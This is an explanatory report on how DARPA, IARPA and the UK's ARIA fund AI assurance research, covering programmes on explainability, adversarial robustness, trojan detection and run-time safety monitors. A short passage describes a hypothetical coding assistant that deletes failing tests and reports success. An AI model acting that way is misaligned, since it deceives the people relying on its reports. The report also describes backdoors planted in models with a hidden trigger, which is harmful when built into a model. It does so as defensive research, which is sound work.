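# ARPA-style agencies funding AI assurance: DARPA, IARPA and the UK's ARIA

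## How ARPA-style agencies work and what AI assurance means

An ARPA-style agency is a public body that hires technical experts for a few years, gives each of them money and wide discretion over how to spend it, and expects them to make progress on one hard problem before they leave. The name comes from the Advanced Research Projects Agency, which the United States Department of Defense set up in 1958 and which is now called the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA). Two later agencies follow its example: the Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), which serves the American intelligence agencies, and the United Kingdom's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA). Since the mid-2010s, DARPA, then IARPA and more recently ARIA have funded research on how to explain, defend, test and verify artificial intelligence. Philanthropic funders (foundations, private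 donors and donor-backed funds) also pay for research on making AI safe, but they work under quite different rules.

### Who founded the agencies, and whom they answer to

According to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency* (2021), the Pentagon created DARPA partly in response to the Soviet launch of Sputnik, the first satellite, in 1957, and partly because promising ideas needed funding for longer than the armed services would usually provide it. The founders kept the agency separate from the research arms of the army, navy and air force, so its work does not have to meet any formal military requirement. DARPA runs no laboratories. In 2021 it had just over 200 government employees, including about 100 programme managers, who paid others to do research. Companies did 62% of the work by value in fiscal year 2020, and universities did 18%.

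DARPA's director reports to the Under Secretary for Research and Engineering in what the government now calls the Department of War. Secretary Pete Hegseth recently tightened that line of command by grouping DARPA with several offices that buy and field technology, all under the current Under Secretary, Emil Michael. The department's *Overhaul of the DoW's Innovation Ecosystem* describes the change, which aims to get new equipment to troops faster. That is somewhat at odds with the wish of DARPA's founders to keep it free of the services' immediate needs.

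IARPA is about half a century younger than DARPA, and was created because the intelligence agencies wanted a similar agency of their own. IARPA's *Our Mission* dates its start to 2007, as part of the plan that set up the Office of the Director of National Intelligence after the attacks of September 2001, though an older IARPA page gives 2006. It began as a merger of research units from the National Security Agency, the CIA and the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, according to Defense One's *The future of intelligence* (2008), and its first permanent director, Lisa Porter, had been a senior scientist at DARPA. IARPA does not deploy technology itself; it gives its results to the intelligence agencies, which decide whether to use them.

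The Director of National Intelligence oversees IARPA. *Senate confirms Clayton as Trump's next intelligence director* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reported that Jay Clayton, a former chairman of the Securities and Exchange Commission, would replace Bill Pulte, the acting director, who had cut the office's staff. Russell Miller has been IARPA's director since December 2025. He is leading the agency through a reorganisation called "ODNI 2.0" (IARPA, *Leadership*).

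ARIA is the youngest of the three and the only one without a defence or intelligence mission. The Act that created it received Royal Assent on 24 February 2022 (*Explanatory Notes*, 2022). The agency came into legal existence in January 2023, according to the *Advanced Research and Invention Agency framework agreement* (2023) from its government sponsor, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT). Parliament asked ARIA to have regard to economic growth, invention and the quality of life in the United Kingdom, and expressly allowed it to favour research with a high risk of failure.

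British ministers have given up an unusual degree of control over ARIA. Under the UK government's *ARIA Framework Agreement* (2023), ARIA chooses its programmes, and people with relevant technical expertise decide which projects to fund. The earlier *ARIA independence agreement*, from its then sponsor department BEIS, limited the minister to a few essential functions: passing on funds from Parliament, making appointments and protecting national security. Section 5 of the *Advanced Research and Invention Agency Act 2022* lets the Secretary of State direct ARIA when they consider it "necessary or expedient in the interests of national security". Ministers still answer to Parliament for the bodies associated with their department (DSIT, 2026), so they are accountable for research choices they have agreed not to make.

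### The ARPA method, step by step

The three agencies share a way of working, and DARPA's Guaranteeing AI Robustness against Deception (GARD) programme is a good example of it. DARPA started GARD in 2019 to protect machine-learning systems from inputs that an attacker has altered to fool them.

The agency first hires a programme manager. IARPA will not start a programme without both a powerful research idea and an exceptional person to run it. Managers come from universities, companies and start-ups. At DARPA they generally stay three to five years, and about a quarter of them leave each year. DARPA regards this turnover as a strength, because people who aren't building a career there have a reason to work quickly. Critics cited by the Congressional Research Service say that successors may repeat old work because nobody remembers it. They also say that because managers find their own replacements,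 the agency can end up drawing on a single network of researchers, most of them men.

The manager then picks a problem and makes the case for it. At DARPA, the head of the technical office and the agency's director must both approve it. GARD's manager, Hava Siegelmann, worked in the Information Innovation Office (called the Information Processing Techniques Office since May 2026; DARPA, 2026). Before GARD began, researchers had published dozens of attacks on machine-learning models and dozens of defences, but most of the defences worked only against particular attacks.

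The agency then calls for proposals. The American agencies do this through a broad agency announcement (BAA), which states a research problem and invites anyone eligible to propose a solution. In *Guaranteeing AI Robustness against Deception (GARD)* (2019), DARPA asked for theory, for defences that would hold against whole classes of attack, and for ways to test them. It ruled out small improvements to current practice and defences against one specific attack.

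The manager's discretion matters most in choosing the teams. DARPA managers may ask outside experts to review proposals but do not have to, and they in effect make the choice, subject to their superiors' agreement. For GARD, the agency promised a scientific review against published criteria and reserved the right to fund any number of the proposals, including none, or only parts of them. Winning teams, which DARPA and IARPA call performers, receive a contract, a grant or a more flexible agreement that is exempt from most procurement rules.

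The programme manager divides the work into technical areas that depend on one another, rather than simply funding the best proposals side by side. GARD, for example, had two areas. Teams in the first studied why models are vulnerable and developed defences. A single team in the second was to build the testbed, the shared software on which everybody's defences would run. No organisation could win a place in both, because DARPA did not want anyone to build the software that would be used to test their own work.

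Programmes are also divided into phases. GARD's 48 months were split into one phase of 12 months and two of 18, with reviews twice a year and numerical targets for each phase. In the first phase, a defence for image systems had to recover more than 30% of the accuracy lost to an attack. The target rose to 70% in the second phase and 95% in the third. Managers set such targets before the work begins and use them to judge whether a project should keep its funding, so a target that measures the wrong thing can do harm for years.

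Finally, somebody other than the performers tests the results. In GARD, a government evaluator, whom DARPA did not recruit through the call, was to devise the attack scenarios and run the trials. IARPA relies even more on independent testing. For its programme on hidden sabotage in AI models, IARPA's *TrojAI* lists four main performers and four testing partners, including the National Institute of Standards and Technology and the Johns Hopkins University Applied Physics Laboratory. IARPA also held frequent contract reviews tied to milestones, according to Government Executive's *Intel Community Scientist Subjects Contracts to Frequent Review* (2017). Writing the test criteria is part of an IARPA programme manager's job, according to the agency's *Our Program Managers*. In *IARPA overview*, former director Matheny listed independent testing among the defining features of an IARPA programme.

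ARIA works in much the same way but uses different terms. It calls its managers programme directors and its performers "Creators", and a director publishes a programme thesis arguing for the work. *Safeguarded AI*, the page for ARIA's main programme on AI assurance, shows the same division into technical areas. A 2026 call under that programme had separate tracks for teams that build and verify security-critical components and teams that attack them.

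### How other funders choose

By contrast, at a research council such as the National Science Foundation, which funds much of the basic research in American universities, programme managers generally inherit their programmes. They must put proposals before panels of fellow scientists, and they choose mainly by the panels' rankings. This protects applicants from one official's blind spots and favourites, but it can work against ideas that divide the experts. If four reviewers give one proposal 9, 9, 2 and 2 out of ten and give another four 7s, the second has the higher average, though the first may be the one worth trying. An ARPA manager can back the first, or fund both and choose between them after testing. The manager can also notice that nobody has proposed a necessary piece of the work and look for someone to do it, which a panel ranking separate applications cannot easily do.

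Philanthropic grant officers also have discretion, but they answer to a donor or a board the donor chose. Their budgets don't need a legislature's vote, and their agreements aren't governed by a procurement code. If the donor trusts the officer, a short conversation and memo may be enough to approve a grant. The usual grant supports work that the recipient has designed and ends with a report. Grant officers seldom split a problem among rival teams and pay another team to score them. They can fund a person, a new organisation or a line of thought that has no measurable target yet. The obvious weakness is dependence on the views of one donor, who can lose interest and end a whole field's support without explaining why to anyone.

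### Assurance, robustness and alignment

AI assurance means the evidence and methods that justify confidence that an AI system will behave as required. For a railway that wants to use cameras and software to spot obstacles on the line, this could include test results from fog and darkness, a list of the conditions in which the system fails, or a proof that the brakes always come on within a second of a warning. Producing a proof of this kind, which a computer can check, is called formal verification. All such evidence applies only to the requirements that somebody wrote down. If the engineers forgot to require that the system also detect people, the proof about the brakes would still be valid, but the system might not issue a warning when a person is on the line.

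Robustness is a system's ability to keep giving correct answers when its inputs change, whether by accident or through tampering. In the GARD call's example, a robust vision system still reads a street sign correctly when there are stickers on it. DARPA left general noise out of GARD because accidental changes and tampering are different problems. The exact pattern that fools a model might almost never occur by chance, but an attacker can produce it every time.

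An attacker can also tamper with a model earlier, while it is being trained. IARPA gives the example of a system that distinguishes soldiers from civilians by their fatigues. Someone has secretly trained it to classify anyone wearing a military patch as a civilian. Computer scientists call this a backdoor, and IARPA calls it a trojan. The system gives correct answers when the patch is absent, so ordinary tests are likely to miss the fault.

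An AI system is aligned if it pursues the aims its developers intended. For example, developers who build a coding assistant intend it to make a program pass its tests by fixing the program, but a misaligned assistant might delete the failing tests and report success. Misalignment does not require an outside attacker, so an assistant that is robust to altered inputs could still delete the tests every time.

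### The programmes

The agencies have put their questions about AI roughly in this order. Two rows group several related programmes.

| Programme | Agency | Years | Question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explainable AI | DARPA | 2015–2021 | Can an AI system explain its decisions to the people who use it? |
| Programmes on unfamiliar situations and self-assessed competence | DARPA | from 2017 | Can a system cope with conditions it has not met before, and judge when it is out of its depth? |
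| GARD | DARPA | from 2019 | Can general defences protect machine learning from deceptive inputs? |
| TrojAI | IARPA | 2019–2026 | Can an inspector find a backdoor in a finished model? |
| AI Cyber Challenge | DARPA | 2023–2025 | Can software find and repair security flaws without human help? |
| Safeguarded AI | ARIA | from 2024 | Can mathematical proof provide guarantees for what AI systems produce and control? |
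| Newer American programmes | DARPA and IARPA | from 2022 | What can officials establish about newer AI systems before they rely on them? |

Whether ARPA-style agencies can do what philanthropic funders do depends partly on speed. A manager who doesn't need a panel's approval should be able to move quickly, but public money brings calls for proposals, deadlines and contract negotiations that a donor can skip. It is harder to predict how much risk the agencies will take. All three say they tolerate failure, and ARIA's founding statute provides for it, but a programme with numerical targets and an outside examiner may drift towards problems that someone already knows how to measure.

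DARPA describes its mission as creating and preventing technological surprise for national security, and IARPA exists to give the intelligence agencies an advantage over adversaries. With missions like these, the research has a customer and Congress has a reason to keep funding it. Researchers who have an adversary in mind also tend to study deliberate attacks, such as adversarial stickers and trojans. When a coding assistant deletes its tests, no adversary is involved, and it is less clear who in a defence agency is responsible for that kind of failure.

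## DARPA's Explainable AI programme, 2015 to 2021

DARPA's Explainable AI (XAI) programme aimed to build machine-learning systems that could explain their behaviour to users. The agency planned the programme in 2015 and funded research from 2017 to 2021. Early AI programs followed hand-written rules, so they could list the steps behind each conclusion. Gunning and Aha explain in *DARPA's Explainable Artificial Intelligence Program* (2019) that these lists did not meet users' needs and that the programs worked poorly in real-world conditions. Neural networks work much better in those conditions, but they form their own internal patterns from examples, and nobody can work out the reason for a decision by reading a network's millions of numbers.

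DARPA had two kinds of user in mind. One was the intelligence analyst whose software flags events of interest in huge collections of video and text. Many of the alerts are false alarms, so the analyst has to decide which to pursue. The other was the operator who sends an unmanned vehicle on a long mission controlled by machine-learning software. David Gunning, the programme manager, told AFCEA, an association for military communications and electronics, that when the vehicle returns, its operator will want a debrief on why it succeeded, failed or turned around.

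In *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2016), his briefing to prospective bidders, Gunning listed questions that a user should be able to answer, including when the system fails and when to trust it. He wanted users to have appropriate trust in the system, which sometimes means trusting it less. Even a clear explanation does harm if it persuades an analyst to accept a false alarm.

### How DARPA organised the work

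Eleven teams built explainable systems, and each had to combine machine learning with research on how people use computers. They included teams from Oregon State University, the contractor Raytheon BBN and the University of California, Berkeley. Five teams worked on the analyst's problem, three on the operator's and three on both.

DARPA assumed that the most accurate models tend to be the hardest to explain, and it funded several approaches to the problem. Some teams altered neural networks so that their internal parts represented things people recognise, such as the wheels and handlebars of a bicycle. Others used models with a more readable structure, such as networks of cause and effect. Others left the model unchanged and inferred how it worked by changing its inputs and watching its outputs.

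A twelfth team, led by the Florida Institute for Human and Machine Cognition, studied the psychology of explanation. The Naval Research Laboratory was the evaluator. With that team's help, it wrote a template for experiments in which people did a task under four conditions: using a new system with full explanations, partial explanations or no explanations, and using a conventional system that could not produce explanations. A team may have to change a model to make it explainable, and comparing the last two conditions isolates the effect of that change from the effect of the explanations. The laboratory also measured separately, among other things, whether users liked an explanation, whether they could predict the system's behaviour and whether they did the task better, since these are easy to confuse.

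During the 18-month first phase, which began in May 2017, the teams demonstrated their systems on problems they had chosen themselves. Gunning originally planned for the evaluator to set common problems for all the systems in the 30-month second phase, but by 2019 the developers and the evaluator were to choose them together. He had also wanted the psychology team to produce a computational model, software that would predict how well an explanation works, but the 2019 schedule called for a theoretical model instead. These changes were reasonable in a young field, where a tool for searching video has little in common with one for flying a drone, but they made it harder to rank the programme's methods against one another.

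### Explaining a picture

A saliency map is a copy of an image, coloured to show which parts most affected a model's answer. *RISE* (Petsiuk, Das and Saenko, 2018), partly funded by XAI, introduced a way to make one without access to the model's internals. In the paper's example, a network given a photograph of several sheep reports a cow. The saliency map for "cow" highlights the one black sheep. The researchers suspected that the network had seen few black sheep in training.

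To make the map, the software hides random parts of the photograph, runs the network on what remains and records the score for "cow". It repeats this thousands of times (8,000 for one of the networks in the paper). Each mask starts as a grid of seven by seven squares. The software turns each square on or off at random, enlarges the grid to the size of the image with soft edges, and shifts it by a random distance. It does not hide pixels one by one, because small scattered changes can make a network's scores jump about. The importance of a pixel λ is roughly the average score over the masks that leave it visible:

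S(λ) ≈ [f(I ⊙ M₁) × M₁(λ) + … + f(I ⊙ M_N) × M_N(λ)] / (N × E[M])

Here, I is the image, f is the network's score and N is the number of masks. Each mask M has a value between 0 (hidden) and 1 (visible) at every pixel, and E[M] is the average mask value, here one half. ⊙ means multiplying the image and mask pixel by pixel. If the "cow" score averages 0.30 when a pixel on the black sheep is visible and 0.12 when a patch of grass is visible, the map colours the sheep more strongly than the grass.

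Petsiuk and his colleagues tested their maps by deleting the most important pixels first and measuring how quickly the network's score fell. A faster fall leaves a smaller area under the curve, which indicates a better map. On a standard network, RISE maps had an average area of 0.108, compared with 0.122 for LIME, an earlier method that also works without access to the model's internals, and 0.123 for Grad-CAM, which needs that access. The test does not depend on anyone's opinion of where the network ought to look, so if a network recognises cows by the grass around them, a good map highlights the grass.

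The method is slow, because it runs the network thousands of times for one image, and some of its maps are noisy. In *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019) reviewed how researchers used saliency maps for game-playing agents and found that the researchers' explanations were often subjective and impossible to refute. The three worked at the University of Massachusetts, which also had researchers on one of the XAI teams. They proposed treating each explanation as a hypothesis and testing it by asking what the agent would do if the game were different. After doing this with Atari games, they concluded that saliency maps are better for exploring an agent's behaviour than for explaining it.

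### Explaining a choice

A drone or a game-playing agent makes a series of choices, and it often learns to make them by reinforcement, meaning trial and error with rewards. For each action a in a situation s, the agent estimates Q(s, a), the total reward it can expect from then on, and takes the action with the highest figure. A single total gives a user no idea of the reasons. Juozapaitis, Koul and colleagues, in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Reward Decomposition*, therefore split the reward into meaningful types, so that

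Q(s, a) = Q₁(s, a) + Q₂(s, a) + …

with one term for each type. Suppose a tank can attack to the north, where it expects 100 points for damaging enemies and minus 60 for harming friends, or to the south, where it expects 50 and minus 5. The totals are 40 and 45, so it goes south. A user who sees a bar for each type can tell that the tank gave up enemy damage to spare its friends. The bars add up to the totals that the agent actually compares, so they are part of its own calculation and not an approximation made afterwards.

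### The Oregon State experiments

Researchers at Oregon State University tested two kinds of explanation, saliency maps and reward bars, on people who knew little about AI (Anderson, Dodge and colleagues, *Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals*, 2019). They recruited 124 participants, excluding computer science students and anyone who had taken an AI course. The participants followed an agent through 14 decisions in a simple war game. Each time, they predicted which of four areas it would attack and then saw what it did. One group got no explanation, one saw saliency maps, one saw reward bars and one saw both. At the end, all the participants wrote down how they thought the agent made its decisions, and the researchers marked the answers.

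Only the group with both explanations described the agent significantly better than the group with none (p = 0.005). The two kinds of explanation also drew attention to different things. Eight participants noticed that the agent overestimated the penalties for hitting its own side, and all eight had seen reward bars. Fifteen noticed that it behaved differently when it was about to die, and ten of them had seen saliency maps. Reward bars were somewhat more useful than saliency maps for predicting the agent's next move, but participants' success varied widely between decisions, and no group showed signs of improving with practice.

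Dodge, Anderson and colleagues describe the team's next attempt in *From "no clear winner" to an effective Explainable Artificial Intelligence process* (2021). They suspected that people could not form a coherent picture of the agent because it lacked a coherent model of the game. So they built an agent that plans ahead in the strategy game StarCraft II, and showed users the futures it had considered. In a study of 22 people, the 11 who saw these futures made 48 remarks about the agent's reasoning that drew on the explanations, while the 11 who saw explanations without futures made 20. That is encouraging, but the study was small and a count of remarks is a loose measure of understanding.

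The researchers also noticed that participants spent much of their effort working out how to use the explanations. To help them, the researchers borrowed the after-action review, which the US Army had devised in the 1970s. Participants had to write down what they thought should happen next, watch what did happen, explain why it happened, and suggest what the agent should change. In the final experiment, everyone had the same explanations, but only some people followed the review. Those who did filed an average of 13.2 reports of faults in the agent's reasoning, against 6.3 for the rest. They also found more of the agent's ten known faults, and a larger share of their reports were correct. The defence connection was clearly useful here, because the army had spent decades teaching people to learn from what had just happened.

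### Results across the programme

About 12,700 people took part in the programme's user studies, according to *Explainable AI (XAI)*, a presentation by Matt Turek, who managed the programme. About 10,800 of them worked through an experiment on their own, for example on Amazon's Mechanical Turk website, and researchers guided the other 1,900.

Users preferred systems that gave explanations, but the explanations did not always improve their performance. They helped only when the task was hard enough. They were more useful when the AI was wrong, and particularly valuable in unusual cases. They could also hinder users, because interpreting them takes mental effort needed for the task. Users trusted a system much more when they could also give it advice than when it only gave explanations. At Berkeley, for instance, researchers let people give written rules to a self-driving system, which also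 made it safer.

Users can understand a model without doing their own task well. Rutgers University and GE Healthcare built a system that explains a diagnosis of collapsed lung by showing the radiologist selected scans with and without the condition. In a user study, radiologists were better at predicting the algorithm's answer than at identifying the condition. That ability is more useful for checking the algorithm than for helping patients.

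Some gains did not depend on a human reader. Guided Zoom compares the evidence behind a network's answer with the evidence the network used in training, and corrects some mistakes. It raised accuracy from 82.3% to 85.0% on pictures of birds and from 87.5% to 88.9% on aircraft. Carnegie Mellon researchers, working with IARPA's TrojAI programme, also adapted explanation tools to look for backdoors.

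*Brittle AI, Causal Confusion, And Bad Mental Models*, a 2021 retrospective by one of the programme's teams, concluded that many high-scoring reinforcement-learning agents were too brittle to explain. An agent that wins by exploiting a quirk of its training game may have no sensible strategy to describe. The team also found that explanations need a lot of tailoring to each situation, which was a problem for a programme meant to produce reusable software.

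The programme's final delivery was a software toolkit. On its programme page, *Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, DARPA promised a library of machine-learning and interface modules that others could refine for defence or commercial use. The toolkit now has a public website under the name XAITK. Publication made the methods available to people outside the programme, but it doesn't show how many working systems use them.

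### Whether people read explanations

XAI ended just before large language models made fluent written explanations easy to produce. The programme's designers largely took for granted that people pay attention to explanations when they get them, and more recent experiments have tested this assumption.

Spillner, Ringe and colleagues (2025), in *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?*, asked people to predict which university students would drop out, and analysed the answers of 283 participants. Participants made a first choice, saw an AI suggestion that was right 73% of the time, and chose again. In 44.8% of cases, they spent less than five seconds on the AI's explanation. The researchers hid an instruction to pick the wrong answer in one explanation, and 87% of the people who saw that explanation missed it. This was in the easiest task, where the AI agreed with people's first choice,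 so they had little reason to read closely. But participants were not very discerning even when the AI disagreed with them, switching to its answer 48% of the time when it was right and 34% of the time when it was wrong.

A team led from the US Army Research Laboratory found a similar problem with explanations written by a language model (Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues, 2026, *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*). In the study, 320 people judged whether a student would pass a course or whether a person earned more than a certain income. Some saw only the AI's prediction, and others also saw an explanation in a neutral, persuasive or extremely persuasive style. Accuracy did not differ significantly between the groups. People who read neutral explanations followed the AI more often than those who saw only its prediction, and much of the extra reliance on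 explained predictions came in cases where the AI was wrong. The explanations came from GPT-4o, now an old model, but the researchers compared them with text from newer models and did not expect newer models to change the result much.

Explanations can also make people more confident without making them more accurate. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), participants were right 37.0% of the time on their own and 49.8% after seeing the AI's answer. When they also saw its explanation, their confidence rose but their accuracy was 48.8%.

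These results are hard to reconcile with Turek's finding that explanations help more when the AI is wrong. The kind of explanation may account for the difference. A saliency map that highlights the wrong animal exposes a mistake, whereas a language model that has to justify a wrong answer will produce an argument for it. *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (2026), a critique of the field, cites experiments in which people took the presence of an explanation as a sign of competence and did not judge its content. It recommends having users do some of the checking, for example by asking them why the AI might be wrong before they accept its advice. The Oregon State after-action reviews worked in much the same way.

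Another option is to show people the evidence itself. Participants in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) overwhelmingly rated the evidence their most useful source of information, whether or not the AI was right and whether or not they had seen an explanation. Those who reported relying less on the AI were more likely to use the evidence. If intelligence analysts behave the same way, quick access to the original footage may help them more than a paragraph about why the software flagged it.

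## DARPA's programmes on unfamiliar situations and self-assessed competence, from 2017

While the XAI teams were working on explanations, DARPA began three programmes on machines that meet conditions their designers did not plan for. Assured Autonomy, which the agency presented to prospective bidders in August 2017, aimed to keep vehicles safe when a neural network helps to steer them. In 2019 came Competency-Aware Machine Learning (CAML), for systems that can estimate how well they will do a task, and the Science of Artificial Intelligence and Learning for Open-world Novelty (SAIL-ON), for systems that can cope when the rules of their world change. The failures that all three address can happen without an attacker. For example, a network trained only on pictures taken in the morning could fail in afternoon light.

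### Assured Autonomy and the safe backup

Sandeep Neema conceived Assured Autonomy and managed it for most of its life, according to DARPA's *Dr. Sandeep Neema*. He left the agency in September 2022, but DOT&E, the Pentagon's test office, had already listed William Martin as project lead that May in *Assured Autonomy* (2022). In his briefing to bidders, also titled *Assured Autonomy* (2017), Neema began the case for the programme with a RAND Corporation estimate that traditional testing of autonomous driving would take 11 billion miles, 500 years and $6 billion.

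The standard for flight software requires engineers to show that a program meets its written requirements and does nothing else, partly by tracing the code back to those requirements. Darren Cofer of Collins Aerospace, which led one of the programme's teams, explained in *Run-Time Assurance Architecture for Learning-Enabled Systems* (2020) why this doesn't work for neural networks. Nobody chose the individual numbers in a neural network to meet a requirement, so engineers can't trace them back to one.

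DARPA's *Assured Autonomy* points out that existing methods assume a system stops learning once it is deployed. DARPA wanted what it called continual assurance, in which engineers would make a provisional case for a system's safety when they designed it, then keep checking and updating that case while the system was in use.

The main technique for the second half of that job is run-time assurance. A neural network controls the vehicle while a separate monitor runs alongside it. If the vehicle is about to break a safety rule, the monitor switches control to a simpler backup that engineers have been able to verify. They then have to prove only that the monitor, the backup and the switching mechanism work, and don't have to prove anything about the network itself. A monitor can check for unfamiliar inputs, unusual activity inside the network, outputs outside set limits, or a vehicle straying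 from where it should be.

Collins built such a system for an aircraft taxiing on the ground. A neural network estimated from camera images how far the aircraft was from the centre line. Three monitors estimated the same distance by conventional means: one from GPS, one from software that detects the painted line, and one from inertial sensors that measure acceleration. The system took the monitor estimate with the highest confidence and used it to predict whether the aircraft would stray too far. It could then let the aircraft continue, slow it down or stop it.

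Slowing down is a useful compromise between stopping and continuing at full speed, because an aircraft stopped on a runway is also a hazard. Stopping distance grows roughly with the square of speed, so an aircraft at half speed needs about a quarter of the distance. Slowing down also gives the network more time to correct its estimate. Another monitor checked whether the camera images resembled the network's training data, and if they did, the aircraft could return to normal speed.

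To test the arrangement, Cofer's team deliberately trained a poor network, only on morning images, and ran it at four in the afternoon. The monitor intervened and kept the aircraft safe. In a live exercise on a small Boeing test aircraft, the programme's tools detected an obstacle and steered around it. They also stopped the aircraft when something obscured the camera. DARPA's *Progressing Towards Assuredly Safer Autonomous Systems* (2020) reported these results at the end of the 18-month first phase.

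The defence connection gave researchers access to expensive vehicles and the people who run them. Collins worked with the University of California, Berkeley, and the company SGT on the Boeing aircraft. HRL Laboratories fitted an Army off-road vehicle with a verified method for telling the ground from obstacles in laser scans. Vanderbilt University and the University of Pennsylvania worked with Northrop Grumman on an undersea vehicle, which inspected a structure on the seabed without a map of the area. DARPA reported large savings of time and energy on that mission, but Neema said all these technologies needed more work before real-world use.

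The second phase took up collision avoidance because an aircraft in the air, unlike one on the ground, can't stop. The neural network and a conventional backup planner each produce a route. The assurance software predicts where both aircraft will go, checks whether each route keeps them far enough apart, and picks a route. *Next Steps for Trustworthy Machine Learning* (Cofer, 2023) lists tests that included a moving storm and an intentionally defective network.

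Boeing had trained an avoidance system of this kind by trial and error. *Reinforcement Learning-Based Air Traffic Deconfliction* (Osipychev, Margineantu and Chowdhary, 2023) describes tests of it in a detailed simulation and on a full-scale aeroplane. Because a few flights cover only a few of the ways two aircraft can meet, Cofer and two colleagues examined Boeing's collision-avoidance network with Marabou, a program that can prove statements about a neural network over a whole range of inputs. They confirmed that the aircraft always turned away from another aircraft flying in the same direction within 2,750 metres, but found that it did not turn away from an oncoming aircraft at the minimum distance.

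One difficulty with run-time assurance, which Cofer raised himself, is that the monitor and backup have to be easier to verify than the network they guard. This works for taxiing because GPS can locate an aircraft without analysing images. But it is hard to think of a simple check that would detect when a network has failed to recognise a person on the runway.

### CAML and the forecast of success

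DARPA's Competency-Aware Machine Learning (CAML) programme was meant to warn people earlier than a monitor, which reacts when trouble is close, so that they could choose a different machine or watch the one they had more closely. In DARPA's (2019) January announcement, the programme manager, Jiangying Zhou, said that people and machines would work together better if machines could report to their partners which conditions they had little experience of. Between 25 September and 10 October 2019, the agency awarded contracts worth $20.9 million in total to SRI International, Raytheon BBN, Teledyne and BAE Systems, as Military & Aerospace Electronics' *Four U.S. technology companies take on self-aware artificial intelligence* reported. DARPA planned three years of research and a year of demonstrations on military equipment.

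DARPA's call for proposals, *Competency-Aware Machine Learning (CAML)*, asked for systems that use their records to forecast their own behaviour and performance in three steps. The system first records the conditions it has met. It then sorts its behaviour into a few recurring strategies and works out which conditions lead to each, as in the call's example for a self-driving car, "IF dirt road, THEN drive slowly". Finally, it combines the two to state, in words a person can understand, what it is likely to do and how well.

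*Measuring Competency of Machine Learning Systems and Enforcing Reliability* (Planer and Sierchio, 2022) describes how BAE Systems did this for a simulated self-driving car. A neural network estimated the distance to obstacles from camera images, and the car had to manoeuvre around anything within eight metres. The researchers generated 80,000 images in conditions such as rain, snow, dusk and night, and trained the network on half of them. They then grouped the conditions that affected its performance, using a statistical method better known for finding topics in documents.

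To identify the network's strategies, the researchers grouped similar patterns of activity inside it. If darkness normally produces one pattern and the network suddenly shows another associated with sunny weather, it is probably processing the image incorrectly. Other models predicted the network's strategy and accuracy from the conditions. An operator could set a requirement, such as detecting 99% of obstacles in time when it is sunny, and the system would suggest an alternative if the network was likely to fail.

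*A Good Bot Always Knows Its Limitations* (2024) lists the four things DARPA asked the CAML teams to measure. The BAE results are from the programme's second year.

| Measure | Question | BAE Systems' result |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage | Has the system found everything that affects its competence? | Over 95% |
| Correctness | Has it found the effect of each influence? | 90% when predicting a single strategy, 100% when predicting the likely mix |
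| Fidelity | Are its forecasts of its own performance accurate? | 80% with a brief summary of conditions, 99% with the full description |
| Reliability | Does it keep to the level of competence it has stated? | An example, but no score |

Fidelity is closest to what statisticians call calibration. A system is well calibrated if, among all the tasks for which it gives itself a 90% chance, it succeeds about 90% of the time. One common check on such forecasts is the Brier score:

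B = [(p₁ − o₁)² + … + (p_N − o_N)²] / N

Here, p is the forecast chance of success on each of N tasks, and o is 1 if the system succeeded and 0 if it failed. Zero is a perfect score. Suppose a delivery robot forecasts a 90% chance of success on each of ten trips and completes only six. Its score is (6 × 0.01 + 4 × 0.81) / 10, or 0.33. If it had forecast 60% every time, it would have been well calibrated and scored 0.24, but its forecasts still wouldn't help anyone decide which trips to allow. A robot that forecast 95% for the six trips it completed and 10% for the other four would score less than 0.01.

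The BAE figures are promising but inconclusive. Planer and Sierchio say they used the Brier score for fidelity, but they report it as a percentage, with 99% as the better result, and don't explain the conversion. BAE also evaluated its own system, in a simulation whose weather and lighting it had chosen. A forecast based on experience of rain and snow may be excellent in those conditions but useless in a sandstorm. *A Good Bot Always Knows Its Limitations* makes the similar but more general point that an agent usually tests its confidence against its own understanding of the task, which may be wrong.

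One remedy is for the agent to compare its model of the world with what it observes as it goes along. Conlon, Ahmed and Szafir (2023) tested this under a DARPA contract in *Dynamic Competency Self-Assessment for Autonomous Agents*. Their simulated robot had to deliver supplies to one of three places on a 50-by-50 grid while avoiding craters and patches of dust. Before setting out, it simulated the journey to each place, estimated its chance of success, and chose the best. On the way, it compared the number of craters and dust patches it could see with the number it had predicted, using a "surprise index" that adds up the probabilities of all the outcomes less likely than the one observed.

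Suppose the robot estimates a 60% chance of seeing no craters, 30% of one, 8% of two and 2% of three. If it sees one crater, the index is 0.08 + 0.02, or 0.10. If it sees two, the index is 0.02. The robot reassessed its chances whenever the index fell below 0.05, so seeing two craters would make it reassess them and choose its destination again.

Each version of the robot attempted 100 deliveries on a fixed map and 100 on a map that changed after ten steps. On the fixed map, robots that assessed their chances did significantly better than one that picked a destination at random, and reassessment made no difference. On the changing map, the robot that reassessed did significantly better than both the random one and the one that relied on its first estimate. This was still an easy test, because the robot simulated its journeys with a copy of the environment that was accurate except for the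 newly placed obstacles, so it never had to discover that it was wrong about how the world works.

### SAIL-ON and the changed rules

SAIL-ON, managed by Ted Senator, dealt with that harder case. DARPA's call for proposals, *Science of Artificial Intelligence and Learning for Open-world Novelty (SAIL-ON)* (2019), set out 42 months of work in phases of 18, 12 and 12 months. Research began in November 2019. DARPA's *Exhibit R-2, RDT&E Budget Item Justification* (2019), a budget request from the same month as the call, also included plans for work on AI that could handle "unknown unknowns gracefully" without first having to solve the whole problem of artificial intelligence.

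The call defined novelty as a situation that violates a stated or unstated assumption about agents, their environment or the way they interact. In chess, a larger board, a knight that moves differently or a game that you win by losing your pieces would be novel, but a position that nobody has ever played would not, because the rules still hold. The call included a draft hierarchy that sorted such changes into levels by type and degree, and DARPA admitted that it might have the levels in the wrong order or have missed some. Teams were to revise the hierarchy every six months, aiming to turn it into a theory that could predict how hard a given change would be for an AI system.

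As in GARD, DARPA had separate teams build the systems and the tests. Some teams wrote software that generates changes in a particular game or task, and others built agents to cope with those changes, which they were not supposed to be able to predict. Each agent had to work in several settings, so that a team couldn't succeed by learning everything about one game. A separate team from government laboratories checked the results.

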